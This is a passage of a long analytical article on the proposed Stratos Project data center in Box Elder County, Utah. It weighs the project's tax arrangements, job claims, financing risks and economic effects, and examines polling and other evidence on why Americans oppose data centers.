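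The effect on ranching depends on how much land the developers fence off. The Utah Governor's Office says ranchers will be able to lease land back during and after construction. By July most of the cattle had left Bar H Ranch, so the pasture is used for only part of the year. In May Governor Cox said the data center would be limited to 2,000 acres, according to a Deseret News report summarized by Lenz. That is about a tenth of the land remaining in the project, so most of the grazing could continue.

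Most of the land was going to stay undeveloped, so Abbott's objection in May to the loss of "40,000 acres of habitat" overstated the loss. Counting only the land under the buildings would understate it, because roads, fences and pipelines would divide the open land between them, and pronghorn are reluctant to jump fences. Whether the herds could still cross the valley would depend more on where the developers put the fences than on how many acres they build on.

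## How large are the economic benefits, and who receives them?

Britschgi weighs the local harms of data centers against what he calls their "extreme" economic importance. The country gains from data centers, though by less than the investment figures suggest. Box Elder County could collect a lot of tax for a county its size if the Stratos Project reaches full capacity. But O'Leary's company would then get back more property tax each year than the minimum the county is guaranteed from all taxes, and the county gets almost nothing until someone funds construction.

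### Did data centers drive nearly all growth?

Britschgi writes in his cover story that data center investment drove nearly all of the country's economic growth. The best-known version of this claim comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. In September 2025, Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year.

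Furman's category is much broader than data centers, since it includes office laptops and payroll software. The share was also high partly because the rest of the economy barely grew in those six months. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis later attributed about 39 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related investment, which is still a remarkable share but far from nearly all of the growth.

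Furman's figure also includes equipment that companies buy abroad. GDP measures production inside the country, so statisticians subtract imports. When a company buys a $1 million rack of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and GDP stays the same. According to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide for investors by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, physical and electrical infrastructure usually makes up 30 to 50 percent of a data center's capital cost. Most of the rest is computing equipment. If a $10 billion data center includes $6 billion of computing equipment, $5 billion of it imported, building the center adds at most $5 billion to GDP.

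Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in February 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, because so much of the equipment came from Asia. His estimate may be too low, since American companies design most of the chips and keep much of the profit.

None of these figures shows how much the economy would have grown without the boom. Data center builders compete with other businesses for loans, workers and electricity. Furman guessed that without the boom, lower interest rates and power prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere. Higdon, who runs a group that promotes industrial zones, cites an aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, which was the country's second largest until it closed in February. A data center developer bought the site. Stratos would displace less industry, because it would generate its own power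 on land that now mostly feeds cattle.

Britschgi's statement is therefore close to the published calculations for one unusual half-year, but it greatly overstates how much data centers contribute to the country's growth.

Investment figures also leave out the value of what data centers do once they are running. A Southern Urbanism essay defending data centers describes a faulty update at Amazon's Northern Virginia facilities in October 2025 that disrupted more than a thousand services, including Venmo and the Associated Press's main network. The outage supports Britschgi's point that the digital economy depends on data centers, but it shows the value of existing ones, which use only about a third of their electricity for AI. The next 7.5 gigawatts would mostly serve AI, so their value depends on how useful the AI turns out to be.

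### What Box Elder County was promised

The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $16.2 million up front, $30 million a year in the initial phases, $108 million a year at full size, and 2,000 permanent jobs. The county has nearly 60,000 people, so the annual amounts equal about $500 per resident in the initial phases and about $1,800 at full size.

The version of the county's agreement with MIDA that went to MIDA's board in April makes both yearly figures minimums. The money would come from sales taxes and a special tax on energy used in the project area. If those bring in too little, MIDA has to raise the energy tax.

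MIDA may tax energy at up to 6 percent, but the board set the rate for data centers at 0.5 percent to keep the project competitive with other states, according to MIDA's draft minutes (2026). (The county agreement has ".05%," which looks like a misprint because the tax ordinance also has 0.5.) The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Hyperscale’ data center project in Utah* (2026) reported that MIDA's director, Paul Morris, told the board Utah's 4.8 percent sales tax would raise about $250 million a year from the data centers. That implies about $5.2 billion in taxable sales. If nearly all of that is electricity, the price would be a plausible 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour at 9 gigawatts. The 0.5 percent tax would raise about $26 million a year on those sales. A 6 percent tax would raise $312 million, but the data centers might not come at that rate.

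The $30 million minimum assumes a first phase of about 3 gigawatts. O'Leary Digital has since limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts, and the agreement doesn't specify what the county would get from a phase half the size. A proportional share would be $15 million. MIDA has plenty of room to raise the energy tax to make up the difference, but only if data centers are buying power.

The minimums also don't rise with inflation over the 50-year agreement. At 2.5 percent inflation, $108 million in the last year would buy what about $31 million buys today. The county's actual revenue should rise with energy prices, so the lack of an inflation adjustment matters mainly if the project does badly.

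The up-front money isn't due yet either, because the first payment depends on a building permit. Besides public safety, the county's request covered $300,000 for lobbyists and about $625,000 for a project manager. Anne Hansen, the county attorney, told MIDA that "future revenues cannot be relied upon to justify present unfunded obligations," in an email that The Salt Lake Tribune obtained.

### Where the property tax goes

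The owner of a new building normally starts paying ordinary property tax when a county or city issues a certificate of occupancy. MIDA will instead issue a "letter of completion" for the project's data centers and power plants. Their owners will then pay MIDA 1.2 percent of the property's taxable value each year, and MIDA will divide the money under its agreement with the developer.

Box Elder County's ordinary rate is 0.927 percent, so MIDA first refunds the difference on land and buildings. It pays 80 percent of the remainder to O'Leary's company and shares the other 20 percent with the state. It refunds all of the tax on servers and other equipment in the data centers. For a data center with $1 billion in land and buildings and $2 billion in servers, the yearly division would be:

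| | Land and buildings | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at 1.2 percent | $12 million | $24 million |
| Refund to whoever paid it | $2.7 million | $24 million |
| O'Leary's company | $7.4 million | none |
| MIDA and the state | $1.9 million | none |
| Box Elder County | none | none |

MIDA would return about 95 percent of the $36 million to the taxpayer or the developer. At the ordinary rate, the same property would owe about $27.8 million to the county, its schools and other local bodies. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the ordinary tax, because servers lose value quickly.

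State law limits how the developer may spend its 80 percent, and the agreement mentions public infrastructure such as roads and utilities. The Utah Governor's Office promises that the developer, "not county taxpayers," will pay for all of this infrastructure. That is accurate, but the developer would pay for some of it with property tax that MIDA had returned to it.

Morris told the board that MIDA would receive about $49 million a year at 9 gigawatts. MIDA splits its 20 percent with the state, so the whole 20 percent must be at least $49 million and the developer's 80 percent at least $196 million. The taxes that nobody refunds would then go to:

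| Who gets it | From what | Yearly amount at 9 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| State of Utah | Sales tax, plus some property tax | $250 million or more |
| O'Leary's company | Property tax | $196 million or more |
| Box Elder County | Energy and sales taxes | $108 million or more |
| MIDA | Property tax | About $49 million |

By these estimates, the developer would get about a third of the money and the county about 18 percent. The figures come from officials promoting the project and assume it grows to a size it may never reach. The proportions matter more than the totals, and they wouldn't change much if the project stopped at 7.5 gigawatts.

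Schools have no guaranteed share of the revenue. Ordinary property tax would support them automatically, while MIDA's agreement allows but does not require the county to pass some of its revenue to the school district.

### Loudoun County's better deal

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, cites an estimate by Virginia's then governor that data centers paid Loudoun County $733 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The county calculates that data centers supply almost half of its property tax revenue and pay $26 for every $1 of county services they use. Southern Urbanism reports that Loudoun cut its property tax rate from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2026, and that the rate would be above $1.00 without data centers. The owner of a $700,000 house therefore saves at least $1,365 a year.

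Much of Loudoun's money comes from taxing the computers inside the buildings. MIDA will refund that tax, so Box Elder would earn far less from the same servers. But the Utah project is enormous and Box Elder has far fewer residents, so the county's revenue per person could be about as high as Loudoun's. Loudoun's data center revenue in 2023 was around $1,700 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents, slightly less than the $1,800 per resident that Box Elder would get if the project reaches full size.

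Quincy, Washington, a farming town of 8,500 people, is more like Box Elder. Its roughly thirty data centers pay an estimated 57 percent of property taxes, and the town has built a $120 million high school and a new hospital. Southern Urbanism reports that Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4 percent in 2012 to 6.2 percent in 2024. The data centers probably helped, but a fall that large in a small town could also reflect new residents, better farm incomes or survey error. Quincy is still good evidence that data center taxes can pay for visible public projects.

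### Two thousand jobs, or 4,850?

The Governor's Office writes that the developer "has committed to a projected 2,000 permanent jobs" for county residents, but neither of the April agreements requires the developer to create any jobs or hire locally. The October water application includes restrooms for 4,850 employees, although it describes a smaller project. The engineers may have counted contractors and security guards, or allowed a generous margin.

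Even 2,000 permanent jobs may be too high an estimate. Scott cites studies that found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for every permanent one. At those ratios, the 4,000 to 5,000 construction workers the county expects would mean about 130 to 420 permanent jobs. The ratios are an imperfect guide because different crews would work on different phases over ten years, and because Stratos would also need people to run its power plants. But nobody has published a staffing plan showing where 2,000 jobs would come from.

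The larger job numbers in this debate usually count many more people than data center staff. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, credits data centers with supporting 78,140 jobs in Virginia in 2023. Only 17,900 of those jobs were in data center operations. About 36,700 were in construction, and the rest were at suppliers and at businesses where these workers spent their wages. Many of these workers would have had other jobs if the data centers had gone elsewhere. Virginia's legislative auditors, whose 2024 study Higdon summarizes, found that data centers bring meaningful job growth, but that it tends to taper off after construction.

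Even if the project created 2,000 permanent jobs, the property tax returned to the developer would be at least $98,000 per job each year. That makes it a poor jobs program, though the county could reasonably want it for the revenue alone. Some of the workers would live and shop in other counties. MIDA's agreement with the county bars homes in the project area, except temporary housing for construction workers.

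### "Build it and they will come"

In June, O'Leary gave FOX 13 his fullest account of the financing. He said the first phase would provide 1.4 gigawatts and cost $15 billion, which he would raise by borrowing and selling shares. Technology companies would sign long leases for the space. He named no tenants, saying "We're in a negotiation," and compared the plan to the movie *Field of Dreams*, in which a farmer builds a baseball field and the players turn up.

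The $15 billion probably leaves out the servers. FOX 13 gives an industry estimate of $35 to $50 billion for a data center but doesn't specify its size. That range is common for one gigawatt, including servers. At that rate, a 1.4-gigawatt phase would cost roughly $49 to $70 billion, and the tenants would presumably pay most of it. This helps explain the refund on equipment tax, which would mainly benefit the tenants O'Leary is trying to attract.

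O'Leary Digital has raised or is trying to raise $50 million, which is a third of 1 percent of $15 billion. A small developer can still finance a large campus if a rich company signs a 20-year lease, because banks will lend against the rent. O'Leary told MIDA's board in April that tenants were "knocking on our door," and Deseret News reported in May that he hoped to attract the largest technology companies. The project still has no announced tenant.

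A signed lease would still leave some risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, told FOX 13 that the main danger is a big technology company failing before its lease ends. Newer technology could also reduce the need for data centers. O'Leary replied that companies with long leases have "a lot of skin in the game." They do, but such a lease lasts 20 years, and Box Elder's agreement runs for 50.

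The New Republic argues that even investors are losing from projects like this one. It cites a JPMorgan analysis that more than 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction, and it blames both regulation and local opposition. The figure is a good reason to doubt developers' schedules, but it is weaker evidence that opposition is causing the delays, because shortages of turbines and transformers also delay data centers. Higdon cites a forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed past that year, and lists supply bottlenecks among the industry's problems.

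The contracts would do little to help the county if the money never came. The developer promises MIDA that it will finish power plants able to produce 3 gigawatts by April 2031, and a lack of money would not excuse it from doing so. But if the company fails, MIDA can only ask a court to enforce the promise. It can't collect damages or end the agreement. The county can't sue under that contract because it isn't a party to it. The contract estimates that the first phase will cost the developer "hundreds of millions of dollars more," a small fraction of O'Leary's $15 billion.

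The county would lose little money if construction never started, since it isn't lending to the project or guaranteeing its debts. A half-built campus would be worse, because the county might have hired firefighters and deputies expecting revenue that arrived late or not at all. The three up-front payments cover part of that risk.

### Is a special tax deal a property right?

Reason defended the county's vote partly by arguing that landowners should be free to build. The Pacific Legal Foundation also supports the project, but argues that Utah should tax all businesses neutrally instead of making "one-off deals." It writes that if a tax on equipment discourages investment, the state should fix the tax for everyone. MIDA won't refund the tax that a machine shop in Tremonton pays on its equipment, although that equipment also loses value.

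Morris answers that the technology companies wouldn't come without the refund. That could well be true, because they can choose among many states. According to Scott, 36 states have subsidies specifically for data centers, and Texas alone reportedly spent $1 billion on them in fiscal 2025. But when most states offer a similar deal, much of the money only offsets what other states are paying. Utah may still lose the project if it alone stops offering the refund. For the country as a whole, the benefits Britschgi describes depend little on which state hosts the servers.

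Besides tax refunds, the development agreement gives O'Leary's company exclusive rights to develop power plants, data centers and advanced manufacturing anywhere in the project area once it finishes the first phase. A rancher who kept his land there and wanted to host a competing data center would need the company's consent. The company must be reasonable about giving consent only if it is unable or unwilling to build such projects itself within a reasonable time. It may also acquire the exclusive right to connect the area to the Ruby Pipeline. A developer might need such protection before spending billions on shared roads and power lines, but a libertarian has good reason to object because it restricts what other owners can do with their property.

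### Small gains for many, large costs for a few

A project can be good for the country and bad for the place that hosts it. Suppose a data center gives each of 340 million Americans $1 a year in benefits and costs each of 60,000 local residents $1,000. The country gains $340 million and the county loses $60 million, so the project is worth building. The residents are still right to oppose it unless someone pays them at least $60 million. Southern Urbanism similarly argues that the benefits are too spread out for anyone to notice, but it describes the local costs as mostly imagined.

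The taxes can be seen as payment for the county's cooperation. Box Elder gave its permanent consent in return for minimum payments that depend on a tenant nobody has found. A larger share of the property tax, or payments due on fixed dates whether or not construction started, would have protected the county better, though the developer might have refused.

The payments also don't match the harms very well. The landowners get whatever O'Leary's company pays for the land, while a neighboring rancher who hears the generators benefits only from better county services. People in Ogden and Salt Lake City could breathe some of the power plant's pollution, but they live outside Box Elder County and would benefit only through the state's share of the taxes.

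## Why do people oppose data centers?

Most opponents give local reasons, such as water, power bills and how officials made the decision. Distrust of AI and the companies behind it adds to the opposition, which helps explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses and other large buildings. Britschgi blames NIMBYism and a general fear of technology, and national polls partly support both explanations. In Box Elder County, though, many people had specific objections, and nobody had published the studies that might have answered them.

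### What each explanation predicts

If opponents are NIMBYs, they should accept data centers elsewhere, and opposition should fall with distance. If they fear AI, they should object to a data center 1,000 miles away almost as much as to one nearby, and they should care what the servers are for. If they distrust the process, they should object less when officials consult them early.

Stronger opposition among people who live near a data center could come from NIMBY feeling or from a well-founded worry about harm, because noise and smog are also worse nearby. How opponents respond to evidence can help tell the two apart. A rancher who fears losing a spring should worry less if a good study finds the spring is safe, while someone who simply doesn't want the building nearby will probably find another objection.

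### How many people object

In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, while only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant there, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup concluded that most Americans have a "not in my backyard" attitude, but it asked only about their own area, so its results don't separate people who object only to nearby data centers from those who oppose them everywhere.

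Measured opposition depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at 49 percent in February and March, about when Gallup found 71 percent. Annenberg separately counts people who neither support nor oppose data centers, and Gallup asked specifically about data centers for AI. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) also specified AI and found high opposition.

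ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) gives the lowest recent figure, from a poll on ten kinds of local development. The newest figure is from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) covered data centers within three miles of people's homes.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | People asked | Subject of the question | Opposed |
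|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | AI data center in their area | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June | More than 3,200 adults | AI data center in their area | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% |
| ITIF | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | New data center in their community | 46% |
| POLITICO | October | Americans nationwide | Data center within three miles of home | 50% |
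| Rasmussen Reports | November | Voters | Data center built locally | 57% |

Polls that repeated the same question all found growing opposition. Opposition rose by 12 points in about four months in Annenberg's polling, and from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October in POLITICO's. Kennedy (2026) reported in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent between January and August.

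### Opponents in both parties

Annenberg found that 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents oppose local data centers. Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that conservative Republicans are more likely than moderate ones to oppose them, by 53 percent to 44. Republican officials tend to complain about tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democratic officials talk more about the environment. Ordinary opponents differ less by party. When the National Security Institute asked people to explain their views, opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" most often.

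Brenna Williams, the Republican who leads BEAR, told New Lines Magazine, "My son's a Marxist, my husband's MAGA and I'm somewhere in between." The magazine also quoted James Stambridge, a mechanic at a May rally against the Stratos Project, who asked, "Who's getting the money for it?" Stambridge had stepped away from a far-right militia to fight the data center.

### Does opposition fall with distance?

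Many people oppose data centers wherever they are built. In April, fewer than four in ten voters supported building them anywhere in the country, and even fewer supported them in their own community or on land near their homes, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, tested the NIMBY explanation more directly. In March they asked 2,187 people about a national ban, and 35 percent supported one. They asked the rest about a state ban, and then asked those who still hadn't supported a ban about a county one. This brought the total supporting some ban to 46 percent and then 52 percent. Two thirds of those people therefore wanted a national ban, whereas a NIMBY would object only to data centers nearby. However, about 10 percent of the sample gave confused answers,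 supporting both a ban and a data center in their own county.

Polls suggest that distance from the data center matters more in Utah. The Deseret News and the Hinckley Institute of Politics polled 802 Utah voters on May 15–18, and 53 percent opposed the Stratos Project while 30 percent supported it, according to KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center*. Opposition was 36 percent among Republicans and nearly 85 percent among Democrats. Donald Trump won nearly 80 percent of Box Elder County's vote in 2024. If party alone determined opinion, about 46 percent of the county would have opposed the project, but 71 percent did in the county poll at the end of May.

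O'Leary disputed the county poll the day after its release, as Carlisle reported in *In new interview, O’Leary talks that poll* (2026). Opponents paid for the poll, but an independent firm, Change Research, interviewed the 513 registered voters, according to KSL's *Box Elder County poll finds that large majority, 71% of respondents, oppose*. That makes it less likely that BEAR just polled its own supporters. In the poll, 57 percent said they would vote against any commissioner who had approved the project, and the two who faced primaries in June lost to challengers who won 54 and 52 percent of the vote. True opposition may have been somewhat below 71 percent, but it was probably well above the statewide figure.

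Ranchers near the site disagree about the project, so distance doesn't explain who in the county was for or against it. Tim Douglas ranches about five miles from the site and thinks stopping the project would bring outsiders "one step closer" to telling him what to do with his own land. Odell Rinderknecht, who also runs cattle a few miles away, fears for the spring his herd depends on. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Not all Box Elder County ranchers agree with Utah House speaker* (2026) found that some ranchers worried about roads, water and air while others welcomed the development.

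Most of the comments sent to the county came from people who live elsewhere. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) counted 2,443 comments, of which nearly 15 percent came from county residents and only 35 from outside Utah. One Tremonton resident, Miryelle Woods, submitted the form 11 times, so the total overstates the number of people who commented. Many of the outsiders had a personal stake in the outcome because of the lake and the power plant's pollution.

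### How much of the opposition is about AI?

ITIF's August poll measured how much the purpose of a data center matters. For building more of them somewhere in America, the results were:

| Purpose | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Training AI models | 31% | 33% |

In its press release, ITIF says a majority supports data centers for banking and streaming, but 42 percent is only a plurality. Location seems to matter more than AI in this poll. Opposition was 9 points higher when the stated purpose was AI instead of banking and streaming. But 46 percent opposed a data center in their own community when no purpose was given, 13 points more than opposed AI data centers nationally.

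The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on a randomized experiment that compared people's reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but use a data center to pass judgment on the AI industry.

That conflicts with what opponents told Gallup in April. Half cited the use of resources such as water and energy, and only 14 percent cited a generally negative view of AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Both findings could be correct, because people who dislike AI may give a practical reason when asked why they object.

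Growing fear of AI can't explain the rise in opposition, though. Annenberg found that the share of Americans who expect AI to harm the country was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Opposition to local data centers jumped over the same months. Opposition was also almost the same among people who never use AI (64 percent) and people who use it heavily (60 percent). More people may have started to associate data centers with their existing worries about AI. For example, 69 percent of Americans expect AI to harm personal privacy and data security.

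As recently as November 2025, Americans viewed data centers much as they viewed other industrial projects. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people in which data centers scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. The expected effect on local quality of life predicted people's views nearly three times as strongly as any other factor, including electricity prices.

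### The case for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders opposes new data centers for reasons that have little to do with the people who live near them. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction nationwide.

He argues that AI could eliminate many jobs while most of the gains go to the few people who own the technology, and that those owners are setting its pace before voters have had a say. Companies need more data centers to expand AI quickly, so stopping construction is a practical way to slow them down.

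This argument would still apply to a data center that used no water and lowered everyone's bills, or to one built in another state. Many Americans share his concern about control. In an Annenberg survey, 68 percent said the government has done too little to regulate AI.

A moratorium on buildings is still a blunt way to regulate software. It would also stop data centers meant for banking, unless Congress made an exception, and it would leave existing ones running. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that blocking data centers would reduce investment in the country and make it less competitive. Companies could also build abroad, where American voters would have less control over them. Sanders could answer that a delay is worth some lost investment if the alternative is mass unemployment, but the pause would help workers only if Congress used it to pass laws that protect them.

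### What people in Box Elder County object to

Residents' objections are mostly more concrete than that. The tax breaks were the first thing to anger Williams, a retired econometrician. She asked New Lines Magazine why retired people should "support a bunch of billionaires" when the county had recently raised their property taxes. Knox (2026) reported in *A Box Elder County group wants voters there to decide* that Williams also fears for a bird refuge on the lake and for her grandchildren, who have asthma.

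Water was a sensitive issue in Utah because the state had been asking people to save it. Williams's husband, Alan, complained that officials tell people to stop watering their lawns and then welcome a data center. Karen Marriott's family foundation gave $10 million to help the lake, and the governor thanked her by letter. The project was announced two weeks after that letter, and Marriott said she felt "completely betrayed" by the news.

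Secrecy and pressure from the state made these worries worse. Opponents called the project "a data center with no data" because the developers had published no impact studies or firm plans. Activists found in property records that Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz had recently bought thousands of acres nearby. He later supported a referendum on the project.

Some of the strongest feelings were about the place itself. Brenna Williams talked about barbecues at the Spiral Jetty, a huge earthwork on the lakeshore, and about teaching her children to drive near the refuge. She thought O'Leary would see only "dry sagebrush." This is closer to what people usually mean by NIMBYism, but attachment to a landscape is a real interest, and paying the landowners does not compensate everyone else who loses it.

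The county isn't hostile to industry in general. Northrop Grumman tests rockets and burns waste a few miles from the Douglases' ranch, and the burning sends up black smoke. "We don't even know what it is," Arthur Douglas said. That experience could make people more doubtful when another company promises that its project is harmless.

Ben Abbott, the ecologist who has helped lead the opposition, doesn't fit Britschgi's explanation. He told New Lines Magazine that he had long urged people to calm down about data centers, because Utah's existing ones use a tiny share of the state's water. He objects to Stratos because of its size.

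### Would consulting people help?

Three quarters of voters in the county poll disapproved of how the commissioners approved the project, slightly more than opposed the project itself. The two groups must mostly overlap, so the poll can't show whether the process turned voters against the project or whether they would have disliked any process that approved it.

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, analyzed 798 Reddit posts about data centers and the comments on them. Arguments about resource use made up 43 percent of the opposition, followed by siting and secrecy at 34 percent. Their method tends to overstate opposition, because a post that only expressed concern about water counted as opposition to data centers. Reddit's users also aren't typical of the country. But the ranking is believable, since people elsewhere have similar complaints. Tran writes that officials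 in Hermantown, Minnesota, discussed a data center for more than a year before residents found out.

The best test of whether early consultation reduces opposition would compare similar towns where developers did and did not consult people early. Without that comparison, the evidence is indirect. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, argues from a study of local governments that many communities want time and a fair say, and use moratoriums to get them. Other communities want no data centers at all, and consultation is unlikely to satisfy them.

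Utah Governor Cox said in May that "people are right to push back" because the process "wasn't great," and his economic development director took responsibility for not explaining the project better.

### Can facts change people's minds?

To find out why people oppose data centers, Clark and Halsey (2026) ran an experiment on 2,247 registered voters in December 2025, reported in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in a month, along with an estimate of its electricity use. A random third also read that seven golf courses use about as much water. Another third also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes. More than 60 percent of voters opposed a local data center, and the comparisons made little difference.

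That only weakly supports Britschgi's pessimism. Enough electricity for 100,000 homes sounds like a lot, so the comparison might worry people as easily as calm them. The experiment also didn't test facts about bills or taxes.

By contrast, the Rainey Center, which blames the opposition on misinformation, reports that support rose by a net 31 points when it told voters that modern data centers reuse their water for up to a decade. Masley generally thinks the fears about water are exaggerated, but he distrusts this finding because the survey asked people whether the information had changed their view, and respondents may say yes to be agreeable. A better test would randomly withhold the information from some people and compare the two groups' answers a few weeks later.

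Learning more about data centers doesn't seem to win people over by itself. In January, 67 percent of Americans who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little, according to the Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). But people who already dislike data centers may read more about them.

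Trust may matter more than the facts. Teirstein and Yoder cite a survey in which only 7 percent of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. In Utah, the developers' estimate of their own water use grew about fortyfold between April and October, so people had good reason to doubt the first, reassuring figure.

Money might persuade some people whom arguments don't. The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though about 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that many opponents would accept a data center for enough money. At full size, Stratos would bring Box Elder County about $1,800 per resident each year, so it would take between five and six years to bring in $10,000 per resident,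 and that money would go to the county rather than to residents.

### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told the Deseret News that the outrage is a "moment of technopanic" of the kind that often comes with major changes. *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that the aversion to data centers "borders on mass hysteria" and points out that Loudoun County has lived with them for decades and is among the richest counties in the country.

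Some fears about data centers are exaggerated. A report that circulated in Utah said Stratos could use 50,000 acre-feet of water a year, about 50 times the amount in the October application. In a Pew survey, 21 percent of Americans said data centers are mostly bad for local tax revenue, although even heavily subsidized ones usually pay some tax.

People who live near data centers don't seem to have unusual views of them. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), from a group that campaigns for clean energy, found that suburban and urban voters with data centers nearby view them much as the general population does. These voters should be angrier than everyone else if data centers were terrible neighbors, and calmer if data centers were harmless.

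The panic explanation also doesn't fit well with the ages of opponents. Young people usually accept new technology most easily, but Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, at 70 percent. People can also exaggerate the dangers of data centers in general and still be right about a particular one. The Stratos Project's emissions would be large by any reasonable standard, even though some of its opponents overstated its water use.

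### Who pays for the opposition?

Foreign billionaires have given more than $39 million to the movement against data centers, according to an April report by the American Energy Institute, an advocacy group. According to The Center Square's *Poll*, the group's chief executive, Jason Isaac, said the report showed that the opposition is not "organic or purely local."

Even if the total is right, it is small for a national movement. Teirstein and Yoder count more than 800 groups opposing data centers in 49 states, so the total would come to less than $50,000 per group. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favor rapid AI development, has reportedly raised $125 million. Outside money can pay for lawyers, polls and advertising, and it probably makes some campaigns more effective. But it doesn't show that the people who join those campaigns are insincere, just as O'Leary's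 use of lobbyists doesn't show that the ranchers who support his project are insincere.

National and statewide groups helped opponents in Utah by commissioning the county poll and providing lawyers for the water case. But nobody has shown that money brought out the protesters in May, and thousands of people spent $15 of their own to object to the first water application. When New Lines Magazine asked Brenna Williams whether she had taken money to seek a referendum, she said "the only paid foreigner" involved was O'Leary, who is Canadian. O'Leary has withdrawn his claim about Chinese funding.

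## Has the backlash grown as Reason predicted?

By most measures, the backlash has grown as Reason predicted. Between May and early December 2026, more local governments paused or banned data centers, voters approved nearly every restriction on the November ballot, and prominent politicians in both parties turned against new construction. It is harder to tell whether developers also canceled projects faster after May.

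Reason's forecast was fairly safe, because cancellations had already reached a record in the last quarter of 2025 and then doubled in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had suggested that 2026 would set another record, and described the trend as bearing out a prediction the firm made in late 2024.

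### Canceled and delayed projects

Heatmap News counts only projects that developers canceled after local opposition. The 25 canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo, or about 190 megawatts on average. That is more than four times the capacity of the average operating data center, so opponents were stopping some big projects.

Data Center Watch's longer list, which includes delayed projects, covered about $130 billion worth of projects in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025 and that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 to 833 since the end of that year.

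Other trackers found fewer cancellations. The energy research firm Sightline Climate had nine in its database in February, and most of the troubled projects it followed were only delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News | Canceled after local opposition | 2023 | 2 |
| Heatmap News | Canceled after local opposition | 2024 | 6 |
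| Heatmap News | Canceled after local opposition | 2025 | 25 |
| Heatmap News | Canceled after local opposition | January–March 2026 | 20 |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | January–March 2026 | At least 75 |
| Uptime Intelligence | Canceled, with opposition playing a key role | Early 2026, to February | 4 |
| Sightline Climate | Canceled projects in its database | As of February 2026 | 9 |

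Delays are weaker evidence of a backlash than cancellations because data centers often open late for other reasons. Hiar (2026) reports in *Data center construction delays grow* that Sightline blamed power constraints and equipment shortages, as well as communities, for the delays it expected in 2026. Some of the projects on Data Center Watch's list might therefore have been late even without local opposition. Cancellations have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a developer who has lost a tenant may blame the neighbors instead.

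Sightline's figures offer a rough check on Reason's claim that the cancellations are a byproduct of the boom. Developers planned to open 110 projects in 2025 and 140 in 2026, an increase of 27 percent. Heatmap counted four times as many cancellations in 2025 as in 2024, and nearly as many in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. The comparison is imperfect because many canceled projects would not have opened until years later, but the gap is large enough to suggest that opponents were becoming more effective, as well as having more projects to oppose.

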